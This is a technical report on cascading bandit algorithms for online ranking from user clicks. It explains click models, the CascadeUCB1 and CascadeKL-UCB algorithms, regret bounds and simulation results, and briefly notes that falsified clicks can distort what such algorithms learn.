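# Cascading bandits for online ranking and their exposure to reward manipulation

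## Learning a ranking from clicks

Search engines, online shops and recommendation services answer a request with a short ordered list of items from a much larger stock. Online learning to rank improves such lists while people use them. The system shows each user K of its L items, records the user's clicks, and adjusts the next list. A cascading bandit is an algorithm for this task that assumes users read from the top. It uses the first click on each list to estimate how attractive the items are, then fills the next list with those that look most promising. Reward manipulation here means falsifying those clicks.

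The older approach trains a ranking function once, on labelled data. Li's *Optimizing Ranking Systems Online as Bandits* (2021) describes how companies such as Microsoft and Yahoo did this. They collected queries and documents, had human workers judge the relevance of each document to each query, and kept the function that scored best against those judgements. Li says this is still largely the industry standard. But human judgements are expensive and slow to gather, as *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) points out, and they do not always match what users prefer, so the function that scores best on the labelled set can still serve users poorly. Labels also go out of date. Li gives the example of the query "corona", which mostly referred to a beer brand before January 2020 and to a virus soon afterwards.

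A busy service can collect large numbers of clicks at almost no cost. Clicks come from the people the list is for and reflect changes in taste as they happen, but they are noisy and depend heavily on an item's position in the list. *Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2020) divides the methods that learn from clicks into counterfactual methods, which originally worked offline from stored click logs, and bandit methods, which usually learn online. A bandit algorithm generates its own data by deciding what to show next. If it starts with no data, it has to show untested items to real users, and Li notes that this can lead to large losses at first.

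### The multi-armed bandit

The name "bandit" comes from a gambler facing several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay out at different rates. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses a news site as a running example. The site chooses one headline to show each visitor and observes whether the visitor clicks. Each headline is an arm, and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Each headline has a fixed click probability that the site does not know, and each visit gives the site information only about the headline it showed.

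Suppose visitors click headline A with probability 0.9 and headline B with probability 0.1. An obvious policy is to show each headline once and then always show the one with the higher average so far. Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet (2021), in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, use these two probabilities to show how the policy can fail. There is a 0.1 chance that the first visitor shown A doesn't click and a 0.1 chance that the first visitor shown B does, so both happen one time in a hundred. A's average is then 0 and B's is 1. B's average will fall as more visitors ignore it, but its first click keeps it above 0, so the policy never shows A again and can't find out that A is better.

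Showing the arm with the best record is exploitation. Showing a different arm in order to learn more about it is exploration. A round of exploration may cost a click, while a round of exploitation leaves the site as ignorant of the other arms as it was before. Bandit algorithms are rules for striking this balance, and the usual measure of how well they do so is regret. If μ* is the click probability of the best arm and μ(aₜ) that of the arm shown in round t, then regret after T rounds is

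$$R(T) = T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t).$$

Regret has the same definition for a ranking system, with lists in place of arms. It is the expected number of clicks lost over all rounds compared with always showing the best list.

In the example, each showing of B loses 0.8 of a click on average. The policy gets stuck on B in at least one run out of a hundred, so its expected regret over T rounds is at least about 0.008 T, or 8,000 clicks over a million rounds and 80,000 over ten million (own arithmetic). This linear regret counts as failure because the average loss per round does not shrink toward zero, however much data comes in.

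On any fixed problem, a good algorithm's regret grows only with the logarithm of T, so its loss per round goes to zero. Between a thousand rounds and a million, linear regret increases a thousandfold, while the natural logarithm of T only doubles, from 6.9 to 13.8. Slivkins presents a 1985 result of Lai and Robbins showing that little improvement is possible. If an algorithm's regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T on every problem, then its regret is at least proportional to log T on any problem where the arms differ. The constant depends on the problem and is large when the best arms are nearly equally good and therefore hard to tell apart.

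### Upper confidence bounds

The epsilon-greedy algorithm explores by showing a randomly chosen arm in a small share of the rounds, and it shows the best arm so far in the rest. This avoids the permanent error described above, but the algorithm keeps testing arms that have already performed very poorly. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) proves a bound on its regret that grows as T to the power 2/3, where T is the number of rounds, even when the exploration rate is tuned to T. This is much faster than logarithmic growth.

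An upper confidence bound (UCB) steers exploration towards the arms about which the evidence is thin. The algorithm adds to each arm's average a margin for uncertainty, and shows the arm with the highest total. In UCB1, the standard version, the bound for a single arm a after t rounds is

$$\mathrm{UCB}_t(a) = \hat{\mu}_t(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_t(a)}},$$

where the first term is the arm's average reward so far and nₜ(a) is the number of times the algorithm has shown it. The margin shrinks as the showings accumulate. While the algorithm is busy with other arms it creeps upwards, since ln t keeps growing, and this ensures that no arm stays out of use for good on the strength of a few unlucky rounds.

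Suppose a site has run for 1,000 rounds, showing headline C 900 times with a click rate of 0.60 and headline D 100 times with a click rate of 0.40. The margins are 0.12 for C and 0.37 for D, so the bounds are 0.72 and 0.77, and the algorithm shows D next despite its lower click rate. If D's click rate stays at 0.40, its bound falls below C's after about thirty more showings, and the algorithm returns to C (own arithmetic).

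This keeps regret low whether an arm's bound is high because the arm is good or because the algorithm has hardly tried it. Showing a good arm loses few clicks, and showing a rarely tried arm narrows its margin, so the algorithm cannot choose it for that reason very often. Slivkins shows that if every average lies within its margin of the true value, as is very likely, the chosen arm falls short of the best by at most twice its own margin. The algorithm therefore stops showing an arm that is worse than the best by a gap Δ once twice that arm's margin is smaller than Δ, which takes about 8 ln T / Δ² showings. Each showing adds Δ to the regret, for a total of at most about 8 ln T / Δ. With a gap of 0.2 and a million rounds, that is roughly 2,760 showings and 550 lost clicks, compared with 200,000 lost clicks for a site that always shows the worse arm (own arithmetic).

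These growth rates describe long-run performance, which may take many rounds to reach. In simulations by Jedor and colleagues with many arms and relatively few rounds, the greedy policy did better than UCB. When many arms are nearly as good as the best, the greedy policy quickly settles on one of them while UCB is still in its initial trials. A shop with a large catalogue and little traffic could well be in that position.

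### Position bias and click models

Treating every possible list as an arm is impractical because there are far too many lists. Choosing and ordering 5 items out of 20 gives 1,860,480 lists (own arithmetic), and the algorithm would need that many rounds to try each one once. It is more practical to estimate the quality of each of the L items separately and build the list from the best K. The algorithm then has to infer each item's quality from clicks on a whole list, and the order of the list makes this harder.

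Items low in a list get fewer clicks partly because fewer people look at them. This is position bias. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) cites eye-tracking studies in which users were more likely to see the results at the top of a ranking than those further down. A common way of describing the effect, which *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025) sets out, splits the chance of a click into two factors:

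$$P(\text{click on } e \text{ at position } k) = P(\text{user examines position } k) \times w(e).$$

Here w(e) is the attraction probability of item e, the chance that a user who examines the item clicks it.

The two factors are easy to confuse when only their product is visible. Suppose every user examines the item at the top of the list and one in ten finds it attractive, so its click rate is 0.10. Only one user in five examines the item in fifth place, but 30 per cent of those who do find it attractive, so its click rate is 0.06 (own arithmetic). The second item is three times as attractive, yet a system that sorts by raw click rate leaves it at the bottom. More data of the same kind will not correct the ranking, because the weaker item keeps getting more clicks from its position at the top.

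If the system knows how often users examine each position, it can correct the bias by dividing the click rate by the examination probability. Dividing 0.06 by 0.2 gives the attraction probability of 0.30. The usual recommendation is to measure examination by swapping items at random for a small part of the traffic and observing how their click rates change with position. The correction seems to improve rankings. *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank in eCommerce Search* (2018) trained ranking models for eBay's search engine with and without it, and the corrected models did significantly better on offline metrics, though the comparison did not measure the behaviour of live users.

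The term "bias" is somewhat disputed. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (2026) argues that even a perfectly rational user would respond to position, because the order of the list gives them a reason to. On this view, the effect of position is more than a distortion of fixed preferences. If so, examination rates may well shift when the quality of the ranking changes, and a correction measured on one ranking may not apply to another. Either way, raw click rates are a poor measure of the items themselves.

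A click model is a probabilistic description of how users examine a list and click on it. It is mainly used to interpret missing clicks, since an item without a click may be unattractive or the user may never have reached it, and the click record alone doesn't show which. A click model also assigns an expected number of clicks to every possible list, so a best list can be defined and regret measured against it. In the position-based model, which underlies the formula above, whether a user examines an item depends only on its position. In the cascade model, it also depends on the items higher up, because users stop at the first item that attracts them. *Cascading Bandits* (Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2015) combines this model with upper confidence bounds in an algorithm called CascadeUCB1.

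Such an algorithm is only as reliable as its click model. In *Online Learning to Rank in Stochastic Click Models*, Zoghi, Tunys and colleagues (2017) point out that the theoretical guarantees no longer hold when users follow a different model, and that no single model fits a whole population of users. In their experiments, algorithms designed for one model could settle on worse lists when clicks followed another. They also concede that more clicks do not necessarily mean more satisfied users.

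This approach assumes that the clicks are genuine. In the basic bandit model, each reward is drawn independently from a fixed distribution for that arm, and the algorithm has no evidence of an item's value other than these rewards. Anyone who can imitate users, as in click fraud, or alter click records can therefore shift the averages the algorithm uses to build its next list.

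## The cascade model of user behaviour

*An experimental comparison of click position-bias models* (Craswell and Taylor, 2008) tested the cascade model against three other explanations of position bias by altering the rankings of a major search engine and recording how the clicks changed. Simple position models fitted the data poorly, whether they assumed that attention fades steadily down the page or that some users click the top result regardless of what it is. The cascade model explained the clicks best, though Craswell and Taylor claim this only for the early ranks.

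### From attraction to clicks

The user examines the list in order, starting with the first item. Each item e they examine attracts them with probability w(e), regardless of the other items. If an item attracts them, they click it and leave the list. Otherwise they move on to the next item, if there is one. A list therefore receives at most one click, and the attraction probabilities are the model's only parameters.

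To reach position k, a user must have rejected every item above it. For a list a₁, …, a_K, the probability of examination is therefore

$$P(\text{examine position } k) = \prod_{i=1}^{k-1} \bigl(1 - w(a_i)\bigr).$$

Multiplying by the attraction probability of the item at position k gives the probability of a click there:

$$P(\text{click at position } k) = w(a_k)\prod_{i=1}^{k-1} \bigl(1 - w(a_i)\bigr).$$

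A list goes without a click only when the user rejects all K items, so

$$P(\text{any click}) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{K} \bigl(1 - w(a_i)\bigr).$$

Suppose a list shows three items, A, B and C, in that order, with attraction probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Every user examines A. Half click it, and the other half go on to B. Of those who examine B, 30 per cent click it, which is 15 per cent of all users. The remaining 35 per cent of users reach C, and 20 per cent of them click it. The table compares these figures with those for the reversed list (own arithmetic).

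| Item | Attraction | Examined (A, B, C) | Clicked (A, B, C) | Examined (C, B, A) | Clicked (C, B, A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Any click | | | 0.72 | | 0.72 |

Reversing the list leaves the total click probability at 0.72, because the chance that the user rejects all three items is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.28 in any order. But C's click rate rises from 0.07 to 0.2, even though C is no more attractive, and A's falls from 0.5 to 0.28.

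Swapping an item for a more attractive one lowers the chance that the user rejects the whole list. The best list therefore contains the K most attractive items, in any order. With K = 5, there are 120 equally good orderings.

In the position-based model, the order of the items affects the total click rate. Suppose the three positions have fixed examination probabilities of 1, 0.5 and 0.35. For the list A, B, C, the model predicts the same click rates as the cascade model. For C, B, A, it predicts 0.2, 0.15 and 0.175, a total of 0.525 (own arithmetic). Click rates from a single fixed ranking can't distinguish the two models, which is a good reason to alter the ranking, as Craswell and Taylor did.

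### What the first click reveals

Suppose a user clicks the third item in a list of five. The cascade model assumes that they examined and rejected the first two items, found the third attractive, and never examined the fourth and fifth, so the round gives no information about those last two. If the user clicks nothing, the model assumes that they examined and rejected all five.

Kveton and colleagues express this as a single rule. Let C be the position of the click, with C = ∞ if there is none. The learner then records

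$$\text{observation of } a_k = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } k < C,\\ 1 & \text{if } k = C,\\ \text{none} & \text{if } k > C.\end{cases}$$

If users behave this way, the average of an item's observations estimates its attraction probability without position bias. In the list A, B, C, users click item C in 7 per cent of rounds but examine it in only 35 per cent, and 0.07 / 0.35 gives the correct attraction probability of 0.2. The correction described earlier needed a separate measurement of how often users look at each position, whereas here the first click shows which positions the user examined in that round.

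The number of items the learner observes depends on where the user clicks. A click on the top item yields one observation, and a list without clicks yields K. On average, the list A, B, C yields 1 + 0.5 + 0.35 = 1.85 observations per round, and C, B, A yields 2.36 (own arithmetic). The reversed list gets as many clicks on average and gives the learner more data. Kveton and colleagues also note that order affects the observations but not the reward.

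One reported position thus determines up to K observations, and a wrong report can make several of them wrong, whether the user did not behave as the model assumes or someone falsified the click.

### One list, four explanations

Suppose a user sees A, B and C and clicks both A and C. The cascade model assigns this zero probability. Three other click models allow it, but each implies a different explanation for the clicks.

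In the position-based model, whether the user looks at one position does not depend on the others, so the click on A has no bearing on the click on C. The missing click on B is ambiguous. Given the examination probabilities above, there is a 41 per cent chance that the user looked at B and rejected it, and a 59 per cent chance that they never looked (own arithmetic).

The dependent click model keeps the cascade model's assumption that users read from the top down, but lets them continue after a click. Grotov, Chuklin and colleagues (2015), in *A Comparative Study of Click Models for Web Search*, define it by one extra parameter for each position, the probability that a user who clicks there goes on to the next item. If a user shown A, B and C in that order clicks A and C, they must have examined B and rejected it. The first position's parameter is the probability that a user continues after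 clicking A.

Chapelle and Zhang (2009), in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking*, give a different reason why users continue down the list. They distinguish between attraction, which depends on how an item looks in the list, and satisfaction, which depends on the page behind it. A satisfied user stops, while an unsatisfied user goes on to the next item with probability γ and otherwise gives up. In this model, a user who returns to the list after clicking A was not satisfied with A's page. The cascade model is the special case in which γ = 1 and every click satisfies the user.

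The table compares the four models on this list, using figures calculated for this report. For the dependent click model, the calculations assume a 60 per cent chance that the user continues after clicking the top item. For the dynamic Bayesian network, they assume γ = 0.9 and a 40 per cent chance that A satisfies the user.

| Model | Probability of clicks on A and C only | Examination of B | Reason for going on after A |
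|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 0 | – | Cannot happen |
| Position-based | 0.030 | 41% likely | The two clicks are unrelated |
| Dependent click | 0.042 | Certain | Some users continue after a click |
| Dynamic Bayesian network | 0.034 | Certain | A's page did not satisfy |

The choice of model can change the ranking. If item A attracts 50 per cent of the users who examine it and satisfies 40 per cent of those who click, it satisfies 20 per cent of the users who examine it. If item B attracts 30 per cent and satisfies 90 per cent of those who click, it satisfies 27 per cent. A cascade learner ranks A higher because it gets more clicks, while a learner that counts satisfaction ranks B higher. In practice the difference may be small. When Chapelle and Zhang ranked results by attraction alone, the quality of the ranking fell by 0.5 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

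A learner that uses only the first click would record that A attracted the user and ignore everything below it, including the rejection of B and the interest in C. But if users follow the dependent click model, the observations it keeps are still correct, because that model and the cascade model describe the same behaviour up to the first click. A second click on its own therefore harms the estimates less than one would expect from its zero probability under the cascade model.

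### Where the assumptions fail

The independence assumption is more troublesome. Suppose two listings in a shop are near-duplicates, each with an attraction probability of 0.5, and any user who rejects one would reject the other. The model predicts a click on 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75 per cent of lists that show both. The true figure is 50 per cent, because the second copy adds no clicks. Replacing the copy with an unrelated item of attraction 0.3 raises the true figure to 65 per cent (own arithmetic), so the list of the most attractive items is no longer the best list. This problem is unlikely to be rare, since Li observes that the items with the highest relevance generally come from the same topic.

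Independence also fails when users want different things from the same list. *User Browsing Models* (Srikant, Basu et al., 2010) tested this on sponsored results at Google, using results that had a click somewhere below them and that the user had therefore almost certainly examined. The ratio of actual to expected clicks on these results was about 2.7 times as high when the user had also clicked a result above. If attraction were independent across items, the click above would have made no difference. The paper explains the gap by intent. Someone who searches for a camera model may be about to buy it or may just be reading about it, and the advertisements suit only the buyer.

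Suppose half the users are buyers, and each advertisement attracts 60 per cent of them and no one else. Every advertisement then has an average attraction probability of 0.3, but only about 17 per cent of the users who reach the second one click it, because those who reject the first include all the non-buyers (own arithmetic). The learner therefore underestimates the second advertisement's attraction probability, and position bias returns even though every user reads from the top and clicks at most once. The evidence comes from sponsored results, where users probably differ more sharply in intent than they do in ordinary search results.

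The assumption that users read from top to bottom has better support. Chapelle and Zhang found clicks out of order in roughly 3 per cent of search sessions, though this figure somewhat understates the problem because a session with a single click can't be out of order. Srikant and colleagues found that only about 5 per cent of consecutive click pairs went up the page by more than two positions. *RecGaze* and *Riding the Carousel*, both published in 2025, cite eye-tracking studies that confirm top-down reading of single-column lists in search engines and recommender systems. *RecGaze* also notes that such studies inspired the cascade model. However, Srikant and colleagues cite eye-tracking work in which users first picked out a block of the page and then read down within it.

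The meaning of a missing click is less certain. Chapelle and Zhang found many cases in which users clicked none of the search results because they clicked something else on the page, such as a sponsored link or a spelling suggestion. They also point out that a user may find the answer in the summary and not need to click. In both cases, the cascade model treats every item as rejected.

Some users give up before finding an attractive result. In Chapelle and Zhang's data the best-fitting value of γ was 0.9, so about one unsatisfied user in ten left after each result. At that rate, only 39 per cent of users who find nothing attractive reach the tenth result (own arithmetic). The cascade model assumes that all such users examined and rejected it, and so underestimates how attractive items low on the page are.

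Impatience also makes the order matter. With γ = 0.9, the list A, B, C gets a click from 69 per cent of users and C, B, A from 64 per cent (own arithmetic). A system can guard against losing clicks this way by putting the most attractive items first. Zoghi and colleagues point out that this order is optimal under both the cascade and the position-based model, so using it loses no clicks if the cascade model turns out to be right.

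### How well the model fits click logs

The strongest evidence for the cascade model is that an item's click rate depends on the quality of the items above it. In Chapelle and Zhang's example of British users searching for "myspace", www.myspace.com had a click rate of 0.97 in first place and 0.11 in second place, below uk.myspace.com. Moving from first to second place roughly halved a result's click rate on average, but here the rate fell by a factor of about nine because the result above was what most users wanted. A logistic model with a fixed effect for each position, trained on the sessions in which www.myspace.com appeared lower, predicted a click rate of 0.21 in first place. The dynamic Bayesian network, which like the cascade model assumes that users read from the top down, predicted 0.95.

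Chapelle and Zhang repeated this test on 58 million sessions from a commercial search engine. They hid the sessions in which a result appeared first, fitted each model to the rest, and predicted the result's click rate at the top. The cascade model did better than two position-based models and about as well as the logistic one, while the dynamic Bayesian network did best. But they could apply the cascade model only to sessions with exactly one click, so they discarded the others. This favours the cascade model somewhat, because it can't explain sessions with two clicks. The version that Kveton and colleagues use for cascading bandits also allows lists with no click.

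Grotov and colleagues compared click models on 32 million Yandex search sessions using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts each click. A perplexity of 1 means perfect prediction, and 2 is no better than a coin toss. The cascade model scored 1.355, against 1.318 for the dynamic Bayesian network, 1.320 for the position-based model and 1.322 for the dependent click model. It hardly improved on a baseline that uses each result's raw click rate, which scored 1.359. The cascade model fitted well only for queries where nearly all clicks go to the same result.

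The models ranked differently when the task was to predict a result's click rate at the top of the page. The cascade model had an error of 0.239, compared with 0.354 for the position-based model and 0.286 for the dynamic Bayesian network. Only the dependent click model and a simplified dynamic Bayesian network did better, with 0.212. Under the cascade model, every user examines the top item, so this click rate is the item's attraction probability, which a cascading bandit has to estimate. The model can therefore describe a whole session poorly and still estimate attraction fairly well. But its estimates had almost no relation to human assessors' relevance judgements. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.515, and the best model reached only 0.581.

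Researchers still disagree about which model suits current systems. *Cascade Model-based Propensity Estimation for Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2020) argues that real clicks often follow the cascade model, and that position-based corrections are inaccurate when they do. But Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), who present the click model library *CLAX*, report that neural networks built on the position-based model have become prevalent in industry. The library can fit several click models at once, for data in which people browse differently from one session to the next.

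### Grids and carousels

Most of this evidence comes from single-column search pages. Online shops and image searches often use grids, where the reading order is less clear. *RecGaze* describes eye-tracking studies of image search in which users favoured the middle of the page and skipped whole rows. Zhuang, Qin and colleagues argue in *Cross-Positional Attention for Debiasing Clicks* that click models that assume a fixed reading order generalise poorly to such layouts.

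Streaming services such as Netflix and Spotify use carousels, rows of items on a common theme that the user can swipe sideways. *Riding the Carousel* (2025) describes an extension of the cascade model to this layout, in which users go through the row titles until one interests them and then examine only the items in that row. There has been little data to test this model on. *From Click Modeling to Offline and Off-Policy Evaluation in Carousel Recommendation* (2026) describes the dataset accompanying *RecGaze* as the only eye-tracking data for carousels.

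Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis (2026), in *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence*, used that dataset to check the assumptions. In it, 87 people chose films from screens of ten carousels, each with fifteen films on three pages of five. Across 2,375 screens, users looked at a carousel's title before any of its films in only 2 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the row. When they clicked a film, they had almost always examined the films to its right on the same page, and often those in the rows below. The cascade model would treat all of these films as unseen.

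Kang and colleagues also found that the chance of a click on an examined film depended on its row. In the second column, users clicked 3.9 per cent of the films they examined in the top row and 1.3 per cent in the sixth, although the order of the rows was random. They conclude that these data violate the examination hypothesis, which treats the probability of a click as the product of the probabilities of examination and attraction. This result is weaker than the one about reading order, because the difference between the two rows was significant in only two of the five columns tested, and all participants saw the same 30 screens, so the top row may by chance have had better films.

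The instructions also asked participants to pick exactly one film per screen, so the experiment can't show how often people would click twice. It does show that, in a carousel, the cascade model is more reliable at inferring which films users rejected than which they never examined. Users had examined nearly all the first-page films in the rows above the one they chose, so counting those as rejected is reasonable. But they had also seen and passed over many of the films that the model treats as unexamined, and a cascade learner gets no information from those rejections.

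## How a cascading bandit learns

Kveton and colleagues formalized the cascading bandit as a learning problem in 2015. According to *Minimax Regret for Cascading Bandits* (Vial, Sanghavi and colleagues, 2022), Combes and colleagues introduced the same problem at about the same time.

### The learning problem

Kveton and colleagues represent a cascading bandit as a tuple (E, P, K), where E is the set of L items, P is a probability distribution over which items attract a user, and K is the length of the list. In each round t, a draw from P gives every item e a value xₜ(e), which is 1 if the item would attract that round's user and 0 if not. Draws are independent across rounds.

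P could in principle encode any relation between the items, for instance that whoever likes one camera also likes another. The cascading bandit rules this out by assuming that the outcomes are independent across items:

$$P(x) = \prod_{e \in E} P_e\bigl(x(e)\bigr),$$

where each Pₑ is a Bernoulli distribution (a coin toss) with mean w(e), the item's attraction probability. The near-duplicate listings described earlier violate this assumption. It simplifies the problem enormously, though. With 16 items there are 65,536 possible combinations of outcomes, and the learner has to estimate only 16 numbers (own arithmetic).

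The learner chooses an ordered list Aₜ = (a₁, …, a_K). Its reward f(Aₜ, xₜ) is 1 if the user clicks anything and 0 otherwise. Because the outcomes are independent, the expected reward is the probability of any click given earlier, which depends only on the attraction probabilities. The feedback is the click position, written Cₜ for round t. Regret compares the learner's lists with A*, the list of the K most attractive items:

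$$R(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(f(A^*, x_t) - f(A_t, x_t)\bigr)\right].$$

From the reward alone, the learner could infer only whether the list as a whole had succeeded, but the click position also reveals the outcome of every examined item. This is still less feedback than in the usual combinatorial bandit, where the learner observes the outcome of every item it selects ("semi-bandit feedback"). A list of five items has two possible rewards, six possible click reports and 32 possible sets of outcomes (own arithmetic).

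### CascadeUCB1 step by step

For each item, CascadeUCB1 stores the number of times users have examined it, n(e), and the share of those examinations that ended in a click, ŵ(e).

1. Obtain one observation of every item, so that each counter starts at 1. Every user examines the top position, so the learner can do this in L rounds by putting each item there once.
2. At the start of round t, compute an upper confidence bound for each item:

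$$U_t(e) = \hat{w}(e) + \sqrt{\frac{1.5 \log (t-1)}{n(e)}}.$$

3. Show the K items with the highest bounds.
4. Record the position Cₜ of the click.
5. Go down the list from the first item to the clicked one, or to the end if there was no click. For each item on the way, raise n(e) by one and update ŵ(e), counting the clicked item as 1 and the others as 0. Leave all other items unchanged.

After s examinations, the margin is thus √(1.5 log t / s). By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average strays from its mean, the average of s observations misses the true value by more than this margin with probability at most 2/t³. The constant 1.5 makes such errors rare enough for the regret proof to work. Step 3 needs only a sort, however many lists are possible, because replacing an item with one that has a higher bound always improves the list's optimistic value. The algorithm as stated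 does not specify the order of the K items.

This example shows two rounds with four items and K = 2, after the learner has run for 100 rounds. The table gives each item's clicks over its examinations (own arithmetic).

| Item | Before round 101 | Bound in round 101 | After round 101 | Bound in round 102 | After round 102 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24/60 | 0.739 | 24/61 | 0.730 | 25/62 |
| B | 15/50 | 0.672 | 15/50 | 0.672 | 15/50 |
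| C | 6/30 | 0.680 | 6/30 | 0.680 | 6/30 |
| D | 4/25 | 0.686 | 4/26 | 0.670 | 4/26 |

In round 101 the learner shows A and D. D has the lowest average of the four, 0.16, but the widest margin because it has been examined the fewest times. The user clicks neither item, so both counters rise by one, both averages fall, and D drops from second place to last.

In round 102 the learner shows A and C, and the user clicks A. The learner updates only A's counter, because the model assumes that the user never looked at C. The learner has therefore found out nothing about C, and since C's bound is still the second highest, C appears again in round 103.

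### CascadeKL-UCB and low click rates

CascadeUCB1 gives two items the same margin if users have examined them equally often, even when their average click rates differ. This makes the margin wider than necessary when click rates are low. Clicks on an item that users choose half the time they examine it have a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 0.22 for an item they choose only 5 per cent of the time, so the second item's average becomes accurate after fewer examinations.

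CascadeKL-UCB keeps every other step and replaces the bound. It takes the highest attraction probability q that remains compatible with the data:

$$U_t(e) = \max\bigl\{q \in [\hat{w}(e), 1] : n(e)\, D(\hat{w}(e) \,\|\, q) \le \log t + 3 \log\log t\bigr\}.$$

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily data can tell two probabilities apart:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

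The bound has no closed formula, but D rises steadily as q moves above ŵ(e), so a simple search finds it. Suppose that after 10,000 rounds users have examined an item 500 times and clicked it 5 per cent of the time. CascadeUCB1 gives the item a bound of 0.216, and CascadeKL-UCB gives it 0.124. At a click rate of 50 per cent the bounds are much closer, at 0.666 and 0.624 (own arithmetic). If the weakest item in the current list has a bound of 0.15, CascadeUCB1 keeps testing the item with the 5 per cent click rate, while CascadeKL-UCB has already dropped it.

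### Why a poor item costs something only when users examine it

Suppose the two best items are A and B, with attraction probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, and the learner shows A and then C, which has 0.2. The best list gets a click from 65 per cent of users and this one from 60 per cent. Half the users click A and leave without seeing the second item. The other half reach C, where the probability of a click is 0.1 lower than it would be with B. The expected loss is therefore 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 (own arithmetic).

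Kveton and colleagues prove that this works for any list. They pair each poor item in the list with one of the best K items that is missing from it. If the item aₖ at position k has the partner a*ₖ (a good item is its own partner), the expected loss in that round is exactly

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[\prod_{i<k} (1-w(a_i))\right] \bigl(w(a^*_k) - w(a_k)\bigr) \left[\prod_{j>k} (1-w(a^*_j))\right].$$

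The first bracket is the probability that the user examines position k. The last bracket is at most 1, so dropping it gives an upper bound in which the learner loses at most the gap each time a user examines a poor item. Each examination also adds to that item's counter and narrows its margin, so whenever the learner loses clicks on a poor item, it also collects data that will eventually lead it to remove the item.

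### How large the regret can get

The earlier argument for UCB1 also applies here if we count examinations instead of showings. A poor item can displace a good one only while twice the poor item's margin exceeds the gap Δ between them. With CascadeUCB1's margin, this allows about 6 log T / Δ² examinations of the poor item. Each adds at most Δ to the regret, so together they add at most about 6 log T / Δ.

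A poor item may displace any of K good ones, and adding up K separate limits would multiply the result by K. But a single counter serves for all K comparisons, and using this brings the total down to twice the figure for one comparison. The bound for CascadeUCB1 is

$$R(T) \le \sum_{e=K+1}^{L} \frac{12}{\Delta_{e}} \log T + \frac{\pi^2}{3} L,$$

where Δₑ is the gap between item e and the weakest of the K best items. The second term covers the rounds in which some average lies outside its margin.

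Doubling the number of poor items with a given gap doubles the sum, and so does halving every gap. A longer list lowers the bound if the gaps stay the same, because the best list then leaves out fewer items (own arithmetic).

No reasonable algorithm can do much better. The lower bound of Kveton and colleagues uses problems in which K items have attraction p and all the others p − Δ. It builds on the result of Lai and Robbins described earlier and applies to the same class of algorithms. As T grows, the regret of such an algorithm divided by log T eventually stays at or above

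$$\frac{(L-K)\,\Delta\,(1-p)^{K-1}}{D(p-\Delta \,\|\, p)}.$$

The lower bound is informative when p is about 1/K or less. When p is close to 1, the bound becomes exponentially small because a single good item satisfies nearly everyone. At p = 1/K, the guarantee for CascadeUCB1 can exceed the lower bound by a factor of order K, while the guarantee for CascadeKL-UCB exceeds it only by a factor of order 1 + log(1/Δ), which is about 2.9 for a gap of 0.15 (own arithmetic). Kveton and colleagues left open whether better analysis could remove that factor.

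### The 2015 experiments

The simulations used the same family of problems with p = 0.2, and each figure is an average over 20 runs of 100,000 rounds. "Best first" means the learner ordered its list from highest bound to lowest, and "worst first" means the reverse. These are five of the nine settings.

| L | K | Gap | CascadeUCB1, best first | CascadeUCB1, worst first | CascadeKL-UCB, best first | CascadeKL-UCB, worst first |
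|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 0.15 | 1,290 | 1,160 | 358 | 333 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.15 | 987 | 660 | 275 | 209 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.15 | 575 | 181 | 149 | 60 |
| 32 | 2 | 0.15 | 2,696 | 2,472 | 761 | 716 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.075 | 2,077 | 1,990 | 766 | 786 |

In the first setting, a system that always showed two poor items would lose 26,250 clicks. The upper bound for CascadeUCB1 there is about 12,950, ten times what the algorithm actually lost. The lower bound is about 206, and CascadeKL-UCB's loss was within a factor of two of that, although the lower bound strictly holds only in the limit of many rounds (own arithmetic). The regret followed the theory in the other settings too. It roughly doubled when the number of items doubled, fell as the list grew longer and rose as the gap shrank.

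Showing the least promising item first lowered the regret in 17 of 18 comparisons. The exception is CascadeKL-UCB in the last row above, where the regret rose from 766 to 786, a difference within the error margins, though Kveton and colleagues report a decrease in every setting. They say their analysis can't explain the improvement, but the exact formula for the loss may explain at least part of it. At the bottom of the list, each examination of a poor item adds the full gap to the regret. At the top of a list of eight, it adds the gap times the chance that the user also rejects the seven good items below, which is 0.8⁷ = 0.21 (own arithmetic). The learner gets the same information for about a fifth of the regret, and the saving grows with the length of the list, as it did in the experiments. On a real site this might well backfire, since a page that opens with its weakest item may annoy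 users.

Kveton and colleagues also ran CascadeKL-UCB on simulated users who followed the dynamic Bayesian network model, in which a user may click several items and stops when one satisfies them. They used the last click as a sign of satisfaction. With 16 items, lists of four, and both satisfaction and persistence set to either 1 or 0.7, the regret levelled off in every case, so the algorithm had apparently found the best list even though its assumptions were false. This is encouraging, but the test was mild because all items had the same satisfaction probability, which ruled out items that attract many clicks but satisfy few people.

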